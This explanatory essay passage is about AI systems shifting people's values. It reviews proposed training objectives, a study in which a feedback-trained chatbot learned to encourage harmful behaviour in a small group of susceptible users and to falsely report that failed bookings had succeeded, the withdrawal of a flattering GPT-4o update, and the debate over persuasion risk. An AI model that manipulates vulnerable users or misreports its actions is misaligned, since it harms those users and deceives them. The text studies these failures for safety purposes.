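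All the objectives that reliably protect Nadia from the career plan would also keep Bach from her.

An AI that maximises a person's initial values can still change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial values would push him to become a poet and keep him one even after he came to hate it.

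The last objective in the table is their own proposal, ParetoUD. A plan is acceptable only if it is at least as good as having no AI, according to every set of values the person could come to have. By Nadia's present values, the balance plan earns 18 points over three months, compared with 15 if she plans alone. By her new values, both earn 9. The balance plan therefore passes, but the career plan fails because it earns only 6 by her present values. If planning alone earned 4 points a month by her new values instead of 3, the balance plan would also fail, with 9 points against 12, and the assistant could not follow either plan.

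Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that following such a rule would probably mean doing nothing in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that any simple solution exists. But they are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which of a person's past or future selves they are serving.

### Removing the reward for influence

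Designers could also try to make sure that an AI gains nothing from changing people's values. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this by giving the agent an objective that ignores part of what an action achieves. In the paper's simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way.

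Their agent instead calculates the reward of each action as if the person would stay where they are. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it has no incentive to cause. Similarly, Nadia's assistant would score its plans as if her values would stay the same. The career plan would then score only 2 points a month, so the assistant would choose balance.

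Farquhar and colleagues call things such as a person's political beliefs *delicate* if it is hard to say which outcome would be good and deliberate influence could easily do harm. Their method removes an AI's incentive to influence delicate things, but it is safe only if accidental influence is harmless. In a simulated recommender system, the method reduced the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because the researchers had assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Chatbots may have the same problem. The non-directive chatbots that briefly shifted people's value priorities had been instructed not to advocate any values, and removing an incentive to influence people can't prevent shifts that happen without one.

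A penalty can cover accidental influence as well. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses records of past behaviour to predict, before launch, how a new recommender would shift people's preferences. It compares the predicted shift with "safe" shifts, such as those expected if people saw random recommendations. The penalty is the difference between how much people value their choices after the predicted shift and how much they would value the same choices after a safe one.

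Suppose that Nadia's safe preferences are her present ones. The career plan then loses 10 − 2 = 8 points in each of the last two months, which reduces its moment-by-moment score from 22 to 6, well below the 18 points for balance. In simulations, a recommender that maximised long-term engagement scored 35% worse on the measure than a short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The researchers did not test the method on real users. The penalty would also subtract 16 points from a plan to teach Nadia to love Bach, unless somebody had listed that change as safe.

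Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences and shouldn't always try to, since teachers and therapists influence them for good reasons. They would limit how an AI may change someone. For example, an AI's plan must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values, and the person must not end up wishing the plan had gone differently. But an assistant that had changed Nadia thoroughly could pass both tests, because her wants, goals, identity and values would all favour her career and she would be glad of the change. Kanwal and Tran also want AI to respect limits on manipulation and keep people's beliefs accurate. In a case like Nadia's, these further limits would have to provide most of the protection, and designers could not set them without a view on what manipulation is.

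### Training on thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on users' approval leads it to manipulate them in practice. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

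In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and gave it a thumbs-up if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began to encourage them. In another, a chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and advise the rest properly. It did this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups. Someone who tested such a model on typical users could easily conclude that it was safe.

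Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding conventional safety data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the training material, but the model did better on standard safety tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

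The booking chatbot comes closest to what Armstrong feared, because it tried to get the user to drop a goal it could not achieve. That was a single goal, though, not a value. The experiments also show only what can happen, since the researchers chose simulated users whose ratings rewarded manipulation.

Later evidence suggests that real users' ratings have a similar flaw. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, and later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues also found that people tend to rate flattering or potentially distorting conversations highly. Developers who train on such ratings have reason to check whether their chatbots have learned to pick out susceptible people, though this evidence doesn't show that any commercial chatbot has.

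### Are human values robust?

How much this matters depends on how easily a capable AI could change people's values. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has compared human values to a machine-learning system that works well on familiar inputs and fails unpredictably on others. People develop their values in response to ordinary situations and other people's arguments. An AI could produce arguments unlike any they have heard, and they might accept conclusions they would reject after careful thought. This could happen even if the AI did not intend it.

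Dai sees only two defences that would work in the long run. Philosophers, perhaps with AI's help, could find a way to tell correct arguments from merely persuasive ones, so that a person's own AI could filter out the merely persuasive ones. Otherwise, people would have to talk only to humans and AIs they already trust. Neither defence is available to Nadia today, although she can at least ask a second chatbot to argue the other side.

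Critics doubt that human minds have weaknesses like those of software, where a single malicious input can take control of every copy of a program. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, sets out their case in *Risks from AI persuasion* before arguing that the danger is still worth taking seriously. Our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and suffered when others manipulated them, so evolution should have made us resistant to most of the easy tricks. The CIA's MKUltra programme had little success in finding methods of mind control during the Cold War, though Barnes suspects it was not very well run. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017, despite efforts to persuade them.

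The evolutionary argument is strongest for brief contact with strangers whom people have reason to distrust, and weaker for an AI with far more practice than any human persuader. Barnes calculates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute practice conversations with people paid $20 an hour. People with certain kinds of brain damage become convinced that impostors have replaced their families, so a mind can hold a belief firmly against overwhelming evidence. But Barnes thinks producing a chosen belief would be much harder than producing one of these natural delusions. Trust may be an exception, since cults seem able to change whom people believe.

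When GPT-3 was a leading language model, Barnes estimated the chances that various kinds of persuasive AI would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. The essay calls these probabilities "very made-up". Barnes gave a 15% chance to an AI that half of people would trust above all other sources for several days, even after a warning that it might be lying. Barnes gave 30% each to a companion with about as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner and to an assistant that people let filter most of their information.

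The last two kinds of AI would rely on months of contact. As Barnes points out, an AI doesn't have to persuade anyone permanently if it can get them to come back before the effect wears off. Later experiments fit this better than the idea that a ten-minute conversation can lastingly change a person's values, since most of AI's effect on people's opinions wore off within months.

Barnes worries most about what groups would do with such systems. People often want to protect their ideology and pass it on to their children, and persuasive AI would make both easier. In the worst case, society could split into groups that no longer listen to each other, or an authoritarian government could become permanent. Even so, Barnes estimated that this threat is about a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems that seek power for themselves.

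Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, questions whether a persuader could give people arbitrary values. If many persuaders compete, those who promote a bizarre aim, such as making as many paperclips as possible, will lose to those who promote something people find attractive. Because people think about what they hear, the winning values might be wiser versions of their present ones. But Christiano adds that new technology can change which values are attractive, so there is no guarantee that we would be happy with the values that win. The change could also be permanent, because people who hold the new values would not want to reverse it.

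Christiano's argument is about society as a whole and assumes that the persuaders compete, so it offers less reassurance about one person who gets most of their advice from one AI. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Grace (2024) suggests that an AI that talks to billions of people could promote a value without arguing for it, by subtly taking it for granted or implying that successful people hold it.

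The critics are probably right that no known sentence works on the mind as an exploit works on a computer. But a developer can't conclude from this that its chatbot doesn't change people's values. The simulated therapy chatbot did harm without a trick that worked on everyone, by finding the few users who were easy to influence.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's rules for its models partly address these problems. The company's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, already ruled out using them for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 reorganisation of the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI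 Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to changing preferences. Under this passage, a model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it. But it should leave the choice to the user, even if it predicts with confidence what they would choose after more thought.

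This is a sensible compromise between initial and final values. Nadia's assistant could ask whether she has thought about her career, but it could not plan her months around a goal it expects her to adopt. The rule is less helpful if the assistant's own questions lead her to adopt the goal. In Armstrong's scenario, too, people would make the final decision themselves, after a conversation that had changed what they wanted.

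Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers some of the same ground, though Mowshowitz notes that it emphasizes character and virtue more than rules. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. Claude should also encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people. The constitution treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This would flag the chatbot in Nadia's case, where a firm secretly paid to have her made more ambitious, but not a slant that neither the model nor its developer had noticed.

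Written rules also don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully meet the new specification and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Even a model that followed these rules perfectly might shift people's value priorities, as the non-directive chatbots briefly did. Developers could test for such shifts with a values questionnaire before releasing a model.

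Developers would then have to decide how large a shift is acceptable, and compared with what. They could compare the chatbot's effect with that of no conversation, a balanced text, or a discussion among people who disagree. Whether the same chatbot is judged acceptable could depend on which comparison they choose, and the passages quoted here do not specify one. If developers allowed no shift at all, they would also rule out an AI tutor that taught Nadia to love Bach.
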